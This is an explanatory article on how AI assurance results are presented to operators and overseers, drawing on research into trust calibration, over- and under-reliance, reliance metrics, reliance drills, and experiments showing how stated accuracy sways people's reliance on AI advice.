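# Presenting AI assurance results to the people who operate and oversee AI systems

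## What AI assurance results are and who has to read them

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is for a stated use. The three verbs come from UK policy and appear in both *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the assurance market by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Measuring and evaluating produce evidence, and communicating gives that evidence to someone who was not there for the tests but has to make a decision based on it. TEA Platform's teaching guide, *Understanding the Assurance Ecosystem*, treats communication as a separate problem because an organisation can have good evidence about its system and still fail to communicate it.

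A growing number of people receive AI assurance results. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to commission an independent audit every year.

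In a hypothetical example, a hospital has a tool that flags chest X-rays for urgent reading. Its developers tested it on 1,000 images, 100 of which showed disease. The tool flagged 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 90 of the other 900.

### Five kinds of result

An assurance result is any output of this work. Five kinds reach the people who have to decide something about a working AI system, whom the word "operators" covers here:

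1. Pre-release test scores. Developers run the system on cases whose answers they already know and count how often it gets them right. The counts for the X-ray tool are a plain example.
2. Audit findings and certificates. Here an outsider gives a judgement. The audit report that the Illinois General Assembly prescribes has to describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A certificate packs the judgement into a pass. One example is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, for which UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has been developing an accreditation scheme.
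3. Assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and its assumptions. For the X-ray tool the claim might be "safe enough to order the reading queue in this hospital", the evidence would include the 1,000-image test, and one assumption would be that this hospital's images resemble the tested ones. If that assumption fails, the claim loses its support, although the test counts are as accurate as before.
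4. Confidence on single outputs. This is the system's own estimate that one particular output is correct. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how AI systems can affect their users' trust, describes an unmanned ground vehicle that must leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. The vehicle can give its human operator a probability of success for the plan it proposes.
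5. Live monitoring. A monitor watches the system at work and raises an alert when something looks wrong. In Israelsen's example, this is the message to the operator that the mission is not going as expected.

Readers can easily mistake one kind of assurance result for another. An Illinois audit finding and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate both concern the organisation and its procedures, and neither gives the rate at which a particular model is right. A hospital that used either in place of the 1,000-image test would be making a mistake that the auditor could not prevent by being more careful.

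Sources also disagree somewhat about what counts as an assurance. Israelsen defines it as any property or behaviour of an AI agent that raises or lowers a user's trust, while DSIT start with the trustworthiness of the system. A calm synthetic voice that carried no information about performance would qualify under Israelsen's definition but not under DSIT's.

### The readers

Five kinds of people read these results, and in the hospital each makes a different decision. The radiologist, who is the front-line user, decides for each image whether to accept the flag. The live supervisor watches the tool across the department and decides whether it should keep running today. The approving manager decided, probably months earlier, whether to buy it and for what work. An auditor or regulator, usually from outside the hospital, decides whether the evidence and the controls meet a standard. The developer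 decides what to fix and whether to release the next version.

Some sources list a wider audience. The TEA Platform includes journalists, activists and the people a system affects, and LOTI's *How to assure trustworthy AI in local government* names the public alongside regulators and internal teams. Patients have a stake in the X-ray tool, but they rarely make decisions about it.

These readers differ in what they already know. DSIT drew on an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and found that familiarity varied widely by method. Nearly all the leaders were familiar with risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%), but 62% were familiar with bias audits and 37% with model cards, which are short standard documents giving a model's purpose, test results and limits. So an approving manager who receives a model card may well never have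 seen one before. Job titles are a poor guide to what each reader needs, so it is better to find out by asking and watching them.

DSIT also ran focus groups with 35 members of the public. Participants often did not want to understand assurance in detail. They judged technology by brand familiarity, word of mouth, and certificates or kitemarks (the British quality stamp), though they asked for more for high-risk uses. DSIT concluded that such "shortcuts" can be an effective way to build trust. That is probably true, but a system with these shortcuts may not deserve the trust, and a sample of 35 people is only limited evidence.

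### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, people mix up trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is a person's belief that the system will do what they need in an uncertain situation. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually does it. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's output.

TEA Platform, following earlier UK government guidance, uses "misplaced trust" for trusting a system that does not merit it and "unjustified mistrust" for rejecting one that does. Misplaced trust exposes people to harm, and unjustified mistrust keeps them from benefiting from a good tool.

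The difference between trust and reliance is less obvious. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard treatment of it, reviews research on trust between people and on trust in machines, from autopilots to pasteurisation plants. Some of that research defined trust as an intention to make oneself vulnerable, and some as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See instead define trust as an attitude and reliance as an action. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

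Factors other than trust affect whether people use a system. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also matters. Lee and See describe a study of a vehicle navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. A radiologist with thirty years of experience reading chest images and a first-year trainee might hold the same opinion of the X-ray tool and still use it quite differently. Anyone who infers trust from behaviour, or behaviour from a trust questionnaire, will therefore sometimes be wrong.

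### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for roughly the same two errors. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

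Automation bias, one route to over-reliance, is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and disregard contradicting information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. It produces errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A radiologist makes the first kind of error by reporting disease on a healthy image because the tool flagged it, and the second by skimming past a diseased image because the tool did not flag it. People are also poor judges of their own susceptibility. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not respond that way.

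People also over-rely on automation when they are short of attention. In the experiments Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all its failures, but people who had to handle several tasks at once, with a highly reliable system, missed many. Later replications with experienced pilots and with rarer faults gave the same result. A radiologist with a full worklist is much closer to the people handling several tasks.

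Lee and See point out that following an imperfect system can be the right policy even though it will sometimes lead to the wrong answer. If the radiologist cannot tell which of the tool's outputs are wrong, following a wrong one need not show excessive trust. The number of wrong outputs that people followed therefore does not by itself show whether they trusted the system too much.

### Calibrated trust and its three bases

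Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below.

Lee and See add two further properties, because trust that is right on average is not enough. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who trusts an excellent tool and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A radiologist with high functional specificity would trust the X-ray tool on one disease and doubt it on another if its performance differed between them. With high temporal specificity, their trust would drop in the week when a new scanner began to produce images unlike those the tool was tested on.

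Operators' trust falls after a fault and recovers only gradually. In one set of experiments that Lee and See report, an equation that included this slow adjustment accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. An operator's response to a live status display therefore depends partly on how much they trusted the system beforehand.

What does trust rest on? Lee and See name three bases:

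- Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. The 1,000-image test belongs here.
- Process is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation. An account of which parts of an image the tool responds to would be information about process.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. The X-ray tool exists to bring urgent images forward. A hospital that treated unflagged images as healthy and stopped reading them would have left that purpose behind.

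Trust in a machine can start with faith in its designers, whereas trust between people often starts with performance and reaches faith only after long acquaintance. Operators who had read a written description of a system's purpose started with high trust based on that purpose, before they had seen how the system performed. Lee and See conclude that performance, process and purpose are kinds of information, and that trust forms from whichever kind is available. Trust that rests on only one of them tends to be fragile.

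Assurance results are particularly important early on, because operators often cannot observe a system that acts on its own until they hand control to it. A system that nobody trusts therefore goes unused and never gets the chance to earn trust. The manager who approves the purchase is in the same position, with only documents and demonstrations to judge by beforehand.

### Quality or presentation

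The evidence in Lee and See is mixed on whether people's trust follows how good a system is or how its results are presented. In simulated plants, operators' trust in an automatic controller fell when it developed a fault, but their trust in similar controllers that worked independently did not, as one would hope. However, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant error did, so even when people could watch the machine directly, their trust did not simply track the size of its errors.

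The people who operate and oversee an AI system usually cannot watch it directly and see it only through a display. Readers found a research article more trustworthy when it came with a formal photograph of its author. Pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it included detailed pictures. In an experiment on warnings, people responded more slowly once false alarms occurred, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect, even though the warnings themselves had not improved. These are old studies of websites and cockpit aids and may not fully apply to current AI, but more recent researchers have tested how presentation affects people's responses to AI by showing them different accuracy figures for the same system.

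Every result has to be presented in some form, and the form can help people use it well. In another of the experiments, participants had to combine several sources of information, and they gave the reliable ones more weight when the display showed each source's reliability by its brightness. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", which is harder when the person choosing the display also has a system to sell. Suppose one hospital receives the X-ray tool's test results as a table of counts and another receives them as a green badge. If the radiologists at the second hospital trust the tool more, the badge has had an effect, but that alone does not show which hospital's level of trust is appropriate.

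## How to judge whether a presentation works

If a green badge raises radiologists' trust in the X-ray tool, the extra trust helps only those who trusted the tool too little before. The vendor would probably call the badge a success simply because trust rose.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured how often doctors wrongly accepted or rejected diagnoses from a simulated AI assistant. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. A display that raised these doctors' trust would have prevented some mistakes and caused others, and a trust rating alone could not show which effect was larger.

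### Comprehension, questionnaires and behaviour

A comprehension question checks whether the reader understood the result. For the X-ray tool, it might be "How many of the 100 diseased images did the tool miss?" (ten) or the more practical "Can you skip an image that it did not flag?" If readers answer wrongly, the display has failed to convey the result. Correct answers are weaker evidence that the display works, because a radiologist can know that the tool misses one diseased image in ten and still skim the unflagged ones at the end of a long shift. Asking people whether they understood gives even weaker evidence, because it relies on their own judgment of their understanding.

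Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", usually on a seven-point scale. They are easy to run and partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation (a correlation of 0.425). People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions also tended to report relying on the AI less. A team that chose its display by questionnaire could therefore reject the one that got people to use the evidence.

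People's reliance on an AI can also change when their trust ratings do not. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Half also saw the words behind the AI's verdict highlighted. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, but the share of cases in which people gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one rose from 30% to 39%. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial that showed them their own mistakes on a logic task. Trust ratings did not change, but the tutorial seemed to improve reliance among people who had overrated themselves and worsen it among people who had underrated themselves, and an average over all participants would have hidden both effects.

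The hospital ultimately cares about how its staff behave. A radiologist makes hundreds of small decisions, so a test can measure their behaviour case by case. The approving manager makes one large decision, so a test for managers would have to be different. For example, it could give some managers the documents for a system that deserves approval and others the documents, in the same format, for one that does not, then count how many in each group approve.

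### Answering twice

Most experiments on reliance now use a design from older research on human advisers. The participant answers a case alone, sees the AI's output and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people's reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them used this design. Srinivasan and Thomason's version had 30 cases. After each one, they told participants the correct answer and asked them to rate their trust from 0 to 10, so that the researchers could compare each rating with what the participant did next.

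The first answer helps show whether the tool influenced the final one. Suppose a radiologist reports disease on an image that the tool correctly flagged. The tool may have changed the radiologist's mind, or the disease may have been obvious without it. Evaluators can tell which happened only by checking what the radiologist answered before seeing the flag.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) raises two objections to the design. People may cling to their first answer, and in many real jobs they give no separate first answer because the AI's output is already on the screen. On the first objection, an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and those who saw it from the start.

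The second objection seems more serious. According to He and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues used a compulsory first answer as one of several devices for reducing over-reliance and found that such devices worked. If so, the standard design reduces some of the over-reliance it is supposed to measure, and a hospital that shows the flag together with the image should expect more over-reliance than the experiments report.

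### Four fractions

Researchers compute several numbers from the two answers. The first pair describes how much people went along with the AI, whether or not it was right:

- The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's.
- The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, out of those where the two disagreed at first. (Some studies divide by all cases instead, so it is worth checking before comparing figures.)

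The other pair takes correctness into account. Schemmer and colleagues introduced both measures, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is one of the recent studies that still use them:

- Relative positive AI reliance, or RAIR, looks only at cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those in which the person switched.
- Relative positive self-reliance, or RSR, looks only at cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those in which the person held firm.

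A perfect user would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so neither score means much without the other.

Both measures leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. This makes sense for measuring influence, but it means neither measure includes a patient whose disease both the radiologist and the tool missed.

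### Two displays compared

In this invented example, a hospital tests two ways of presenting the X-ray tool's output on 200 difficult images, and radiologists decide only whether disease is present. Working alone, the radiologists and the tool are both right on 130 images and both wrong on 10. Only the tool is right on 40, and only the radiologists are right on 20. Assume that radiologists never change an answer the tool agrees with.

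| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 168 of 200 (84%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Switch fraction | 28 of 60 (47%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| RAIR | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| RSR | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Correct, of the 60 disagreements | 40 | 42 |
| Missed corrections | 16 | 4 |
| Accepted AI errors | 4 | 14 |

Radiologists using B read two more images correctly than those using A, a gap that could easily be chance. B also scores higher on agreement and switching, and the radiologists using it would probably say they trusted the tool more. Yet radiologists using B changed 14 correct readings to match the tool's errors, while those using A changed 4.

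B gets more images right overall, but whether it is better than A depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed correction and an accepted AI error both end in a wrong reading, so a hospital that cared only about the number of wrong readings would weigh them equally. But it might consider harm introduced by the tool worse than harm the tool failed to prevent, or it might find that the errors people accept are mostly overlooked disease while the missed corrections are mostly false alarms. If it counted an accepted AI error as three times as bad as a missed correction, A's weighted total would be 16 + 3 × 4 = 28 and B's would be 4 + 3 × 14 = 46, so A does better.

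If an accepted error is *c* times as bad as a missed correction, the total harm is 16 + 4*c* for A and 4 + 14*c* for B. These are equal at *c* = 1.2, so the ranking flips well before the ratio reaches three. Anyone who prefers B is in effect claiming that an accepted error is less than 1.2 times as bad as a missed correction, and the hospital should decide whether it agrees before it sees the results.

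The weighting also changes whether the tool is worth having. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together beat each of them alone. On plain accuracy, B meets this standard, with 172 correct out of 200 against 170 for the tool alone and 150 for the radiologists alone, while A only ties with the tool. With the triple weighting, the weighted error total for disagreements would be 40 if the radiologists always ignored the tool and 60 if they always followed it. A's total of 28 is better than both, while B's 46 is worse than not having the tool.

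A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when a presentation does not help people catch the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised this score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people following correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

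### Why a target for reliance does not fix accuracy

A target for how often people follow the tool would be simpler than the four fractions, but it would not show whether people follow the tool when it is right. If the tool is right two-thirds of the time, people could follow it two-thirds of the time and still accept all of its wrong answers.

A presentation doesn't necessarily work just because people follow the AI as often as it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using an experiment with 12 yes-or-no loan decisions in which the AI was right on 8 (66.7%). Someone who follows the 8 correct recommendations and overrides the 4 wrong ones scores 100%. Someone who follows all 4 wrong recommendations and only 4 of the correct ones also follows the AI on 8 of the 12 decisions,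 but scores 33.3%.

Someone who picked the 8 at random would average about 56%, which is worse than the 66.7% from following the AI every time. So matching the rate does harm if the person can't tell good outputs from bad ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy and *r* for the share of its recommendations that the person follows, both in per cent. Then:

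- the best possible team accuracy is 100 − |*p* − *r*|
- the worst possible is |*p* + *r* − 100|

If an AI is right *p* per cent of the time, anyone who follows it less than 2*p* − 100 per cent of the time must do worse than the AI alone, however well they choose when to follow it. The X-ray tool was right on 900 of its 1,000 test images. If it did as well in the hospital, a radiologist who followed it on fewer than 80 per cent of images could not match it. Very low reliance on a very accurate system is therefore a warning sign in itself. Above that threshold, the rate of reliance is a poor guide to performance, because the range of possible scores is widest when that rate equals the AI's accuracy.

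### Misjudging when to rely, and relying too much overall

People can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases. Somebody who relies on it too much overall may need to be told its real accuracy, while somebody who relies on it in the wrong cases needs help telling when to follow it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two by comparing real people with imaginary ideal ones. They look at cases where the person's own answer and the AI's differ, and they score everything in payoff, so a costly mistake counts for more than a cheap one. They need four scores:

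1. The baseline, which is what someone would get by always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
2. The benchmark, which is what an ideal decision-maker would get by choosing the better answer case by case from the information available.
3. A constrained benchmark, which is what the same ideal decision-maker would get if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
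4. What the real people got.

The gap between the second and third scores is the reliance loss, which comes only from following the AI too much or too little. The gap between the third and fourth scores is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

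When both kinds of error count equally, the baseline for the two displays is 40 (always follow the tool) and the benchmark is 60. Under display A, the radiologists accepted the tool's answer 28 times. An ideal chooser with 28 acceptances would accept only right answers and score 48, so A loses 12 points to under-reliance and 8 to poor discrimination. Under display B, they accepted it 50 times. An ideal chooser with 50 acceptances would have to accept 10 wrong answers and would score 50, so B loses 10 points to over-reliance and 8 to poor discrimination. If accepting a wrong answer counts three times as much as rejecting a right one, each display loses 16 points to poor discrimination, while the reliance loss is 12 for A and 30 for B. Under either weighting, the two displays lose the same amount through poor choices of when to follow the tool, and they differ only in how readily people followed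 it.

The method can overturn researchers' explanation of their own results. Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with law-school admission questions and suspected that the AI's explanations had not improved results because they led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so making those participants more sceptical in general would have barely improved their results.

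The benchmark is the weak point because a score of 60 assumes that someone could tell who was right in every disagreement, and the images may not contain enough information for that. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound of this sort and a lower bound that groups similar cases together, and their conclusions held under both. The framework also needs the person's unaided answer and the correct answer for every case, which an experiment can supply but a working hospital usually cannot.

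### Checks after release

Once the tool is in use, the hospital can calculate something close to an agreement fraction from its ordinary logs. Nobody records what the radiologist would have said without the tool, and the correct answer may not be known for months, if ever.

An organisation can plant errors in an AI system's output and see whether people catch them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call this a reliance drill and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. Their main example is a system that drafts doctors' replies to patients. In about one in a thousand emails, the system would deliberately include a small but medically important mistake. If a doctor tried to send the email, software would block it and warn the doctor.

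They set out five steps:

1. Decide how to impair the AI. The mistake must not be too obvious, and it must make the output worse than what the person would have produced alone. A planted error that no radiologist could have spotted says nothing about over-reliance.
2. Assess the risk. Unannounced drills during real work give the most realistic results and carry the most danger. Staff may need a way to suspend drills in an emergency, and in some settings, such as nuclear command, drills belong only in a training environment.
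3. Run the drill.
4. Check for harm, starting with whether any planted error got through to a real decision.
5. Correct over-reliance, beginning with a simple warning and moving to training. If many people fail, the organisation may need to redesign the process or remove the AI.

Drills can also do less visible harm. Staff may become anxious knowing that their tools might trick them at any moment, or they may avoid the drills by using an unmonitored AI system from the internet. They may also over-correct and reject good advice. The drill would not detect this, because a doctor who distrusted every draft would pass every time. In the terms used above, a drill tests something like RSR but not RAIR. A hospital that runs drills should also track how often staff reject outputs that later prove correct.

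Drills at this rate also give little evidence about individuals. A doctor who sends 50 such emails a day would see about one drill every 20 working days, and one failure is not enough to judge that doctor, although results pooled over a large department could be informative. It is still unclear whether drills reduce over-reliance at all. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer exam questions alone, with AI help, or with AI help and one or two drills, but they report no results.

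Another idea is to estimate trust continuously. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust from ratings and from how often they accept its outputs. It estimates its own trustworthiness from evidence that an observer enters, and shows a warning when the two estimates differ too much. In 15 sessions the prototype tracked changes as intended, but its estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark that had little to do with the task, and it did not intervene sooner when the stakes were higher, as it should have. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer from behaviour alone when trust was very high or very low, and none of their methods was accurate enough. For now, planted errors have the advantage that the right answer is known.

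### What crowd workers cannot show about professionals

Most of the evidence on presentation comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices or crowd workers, about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. The samples are a decent size, averaging about 309 people, so the weakness is mainly in the choice of participants and tasks.

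Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment shows how far test conditions can be from those in a radiology department. Participants got 12 cents for each correct answer. Working alone, they were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so they had little knowledge to help them catch wrong outputs. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose test cases on which it was wrong half the time, because otherwise there would have been too few errors to study. This is a reasonable way to measure RSR, but it meant that participants worked with a system that failed far more often than it normally would. They also had only one short session and got no feedback on the main cases.

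Unlike most crowd workers, a radiologist has the expertise to question the tool's output, is confident in that expertise, and is accountable for the result. Radiologists also use the tool for months, while most studies measure reliance one interaction at a time and few follow how it develops. Expertise should help a radiologist catch the tool's errors, but months of mostly correct flags could make them stop looking. A crowd study can show that a display can shift reliance, and it can rule out displays that confuse almost everyone, but it cannot predict the relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR) to expect in a hospital.

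Studies with professionals are possible but usually small. Srinivasan and Thomason tested lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. In both groups, higher trust went with more acceptance of the AI's answers, which is some reason to think that effects found in lay people have the same direction in professionals. But the experiment had only 20 doctors per condition, recruited online and screened partly by rejecting anyone whose unaided answers were close to random guessing. The doctors chose diagnoses for synthetic patients from a list and learned the right answer immediately after each case, which rarely happens on a ward.

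## How much presentation changes trust when the system stays the same

A fair test of presentation keeps the system's outputs the same and changes only what people read about it. Comparing a hospital that received a table of counts with one that received a green badge would reveal little about presentation, because the hospitals would also differ in staff, patients and scanners. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran a fair test in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, and several later studies build on it.

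### Five accuracy figures for one set of predictions

In the experiment, 1,994 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read a profile of one dater, including how highly that person had rated their date for qualities such as sincerity and fun, and guessed whether the person wanted a second date. They then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer.

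Five groups of participants saw the same 40 predictions about speed dates. Their instructions differed in one sentence, which appeared again beside every prediction. One group read nothing about accuracy, and the other four read that the model had predicted correctly for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large earlier set. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that scored those percentages on 500 other speed daters and made the same predictions for all 40 dates.

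After 20 dates, a feedback screen showed participants their own score so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. It did not show which predictions were wrong. Participants then made predictions for the other 20 dates.

The researchers calculated the agreement fraction and the switch fraction for each half, and at the end asked participants how much they had trusted the model in each half. The table gives eta squared, the share of the variation between participants that stated accuracy accounted for.

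| | Before the feedback screen | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust, 1 to 10 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects are statistically significant, but feedback cut each to roughly a fifth of its earlier size. Before feedback, people who had read a score of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than everyone else, while people who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no score. On these results, a vendor whose system scored 65% would gain little by publishing the score.

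Even the largest of these effects is modest. Stated accuracy explained only about 6% of the variation in switching, presumably because people differ a lot in how readily they change their minds. Half the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer on top of a flat fee, but this had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model. Yin and colleagues caution that the result may not hold when the stakes are as high as a doctor's.

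The participants who trusted the 90% model more may have been reasonable to do so, since a stated accuracy is evidence as well as presentation. Their reaction to the feedback screen is harder to justify. Sixteen right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and a model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right in about 13% of such runs. So unless participants suspected that these dates differed from the test cases, the feedback gave them little reason to discount a figure of 90%, and they probably gave 20 cases too much weight. Yin and colleagues warn designers that people may come to distrust an accurate model if it happens to do badly at first.

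### When results contradict the stated figure

Of the four stated figures, only 95% is hard to reconcile with a score of 16 out of 20. In a second experiment, 757 new participants read a figure of either 60% or 90%, and the researchers chose the dates so that the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20. As in the first experiment, the higher figure led people to follow the model more before they received feedback. After feedback, it still did so among people who learned that the model had scored 100%, but the difference between the 60% and 90% groups was no longer significant among those who learned that it had scored 55%.

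The third experiment, which had 1,042 participants and a wider gap between the stated figures (50% against 90%), suggests that a bad record does not cancel a good claim. The stated figure affected how often people followed the model even after it scored 55%. Yin and colleagues think their sample was too small to detect the effect of the earlier gap, 60% against 90%.

A model that is right 90% of the time would score 11 or fewer out of 20 less than once in 10,000 runs. Anyone who had read 90% and then saw 55% should have concluded that the 90% figure did not apply to these dates. Some people still gave it some weight, which is the best evidence in the three experiments that a presentation can keep influencing people after they have seen results that contradict it.

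The third experiment also varied the accuracy people observed. In the first half, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of 20 cases right, depending on the participant. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of them correct. The better the model had done in the first half, the more often people switched to its answers in the second, whichever stated accuracy they had read. So both the accuracy stated in the instructions and the accuracy people had observed changed how they treated identical predictions.

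"Observed accuracy" is a slightly misleading name for what participants got in these experiments, because they saw a score on a screen and never saw the model make a mistake. The experiments therefore compare two reported numbers, one about other people's cases and one about the participant's own. In a hospital, a radiologist would get a score after every 20 images only if someone had arranged it.

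### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence together

Real systems often show several indicators at once. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested three together by giving 1,224 people the same speed-dating task. Participants saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, an observed accuracy of 55% or 95% after the first 20 dates, and a confidence score beside every prediction. The confidence scores were all between 0.5 and 0.8 for half the participants and all between 0.8 and 1 for the other half. In the second half of the task, everyone again saw identical yes-or-no predictions.

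The next table gives the effect of the higher level of each indicator in that second half. Effects are in Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| | Confidence | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the prediction is correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | no effect found | 0.15 | 0.35 |
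| Switch fraction | no effect found | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | no effect found | 0.10, possibly zero | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on what people did. The two observed figures were 40 points apart and the two stated figures only 30, but that cannot explain a fourfold difference in switching. A higher stated accuracy made people switch more and report more trust only if the model then performed well.

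Confidence scores changed what people said about the predictions but had no detectable effect on whether they followed them. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that participants partly copied the score, because they rated the model's chance of being right on the same 0-to-1 scale. A team that tested its display with only that question would have thought the scores worked. Each participant saw only high or only low scores, so the experiment cannot show whether people use confidence to decide which outputs to check.

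Before the feedback screen, stated accuracy had the larger effect on trust. Among people whose model was about to score 55%, barely better than a coin toss, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised switching by 5.5 percentage points and agreement by 2.9. These people had no way to know how poorly the model would perform.

### Doctors who followed a model before reading about its validation

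The speed-dating experiments tested people without expertise, in a setting very different from medicine. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports data collected in early 2023 from 32 doctors, half in internal medicine and half in cancer and blood diseases. Each doctor chose between two treatments, labelled red and blue, for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

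The doctors received the information in stages and chose a treatment again after each one. They first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, in which patients on the red treatment survived longer without their disease progressing. Next they saw a simulated AI model's predictions for the individual patient. After that, they learned how well the model had done on outside data and whether its training data had included patients like this one.

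In six of the 12 cases, the model contradicted the trial by predicting no survival benefit from red. In five of those six, between 56% and 88% of the doctors switched to blue as soon as they saw the model's predictions, before they knew anything about its quality. In the sixth, where the model also predicted worse side effects from blue, 31% switched.

Learning about the model's quality changed the doctors' confidence more reliably than it changed their decisions. Their confidence rose when they learned that the training data included similar patients and fell when they learned that it didn't. In one case where the data lacked similar patients, 23 of the 32 doctors had already switched to the model's treatment, and only three changed their choice after finding out. In another such case, nine did. The disclosure reassured one doctor, who said, "It gives me more confidence because it's being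 honest about it."

For three of the patients, the doctors also learned whether the model could reproduce the trial's result on matched records of past patients. Their confidence rose when it could and fell when it could not. But 20 of the 32 doctors could not describe the check correctly afterwards. A display can therefore move trust in the right direction even among people who do not understand it, so a poor check with an impressive name might change trust just as much.

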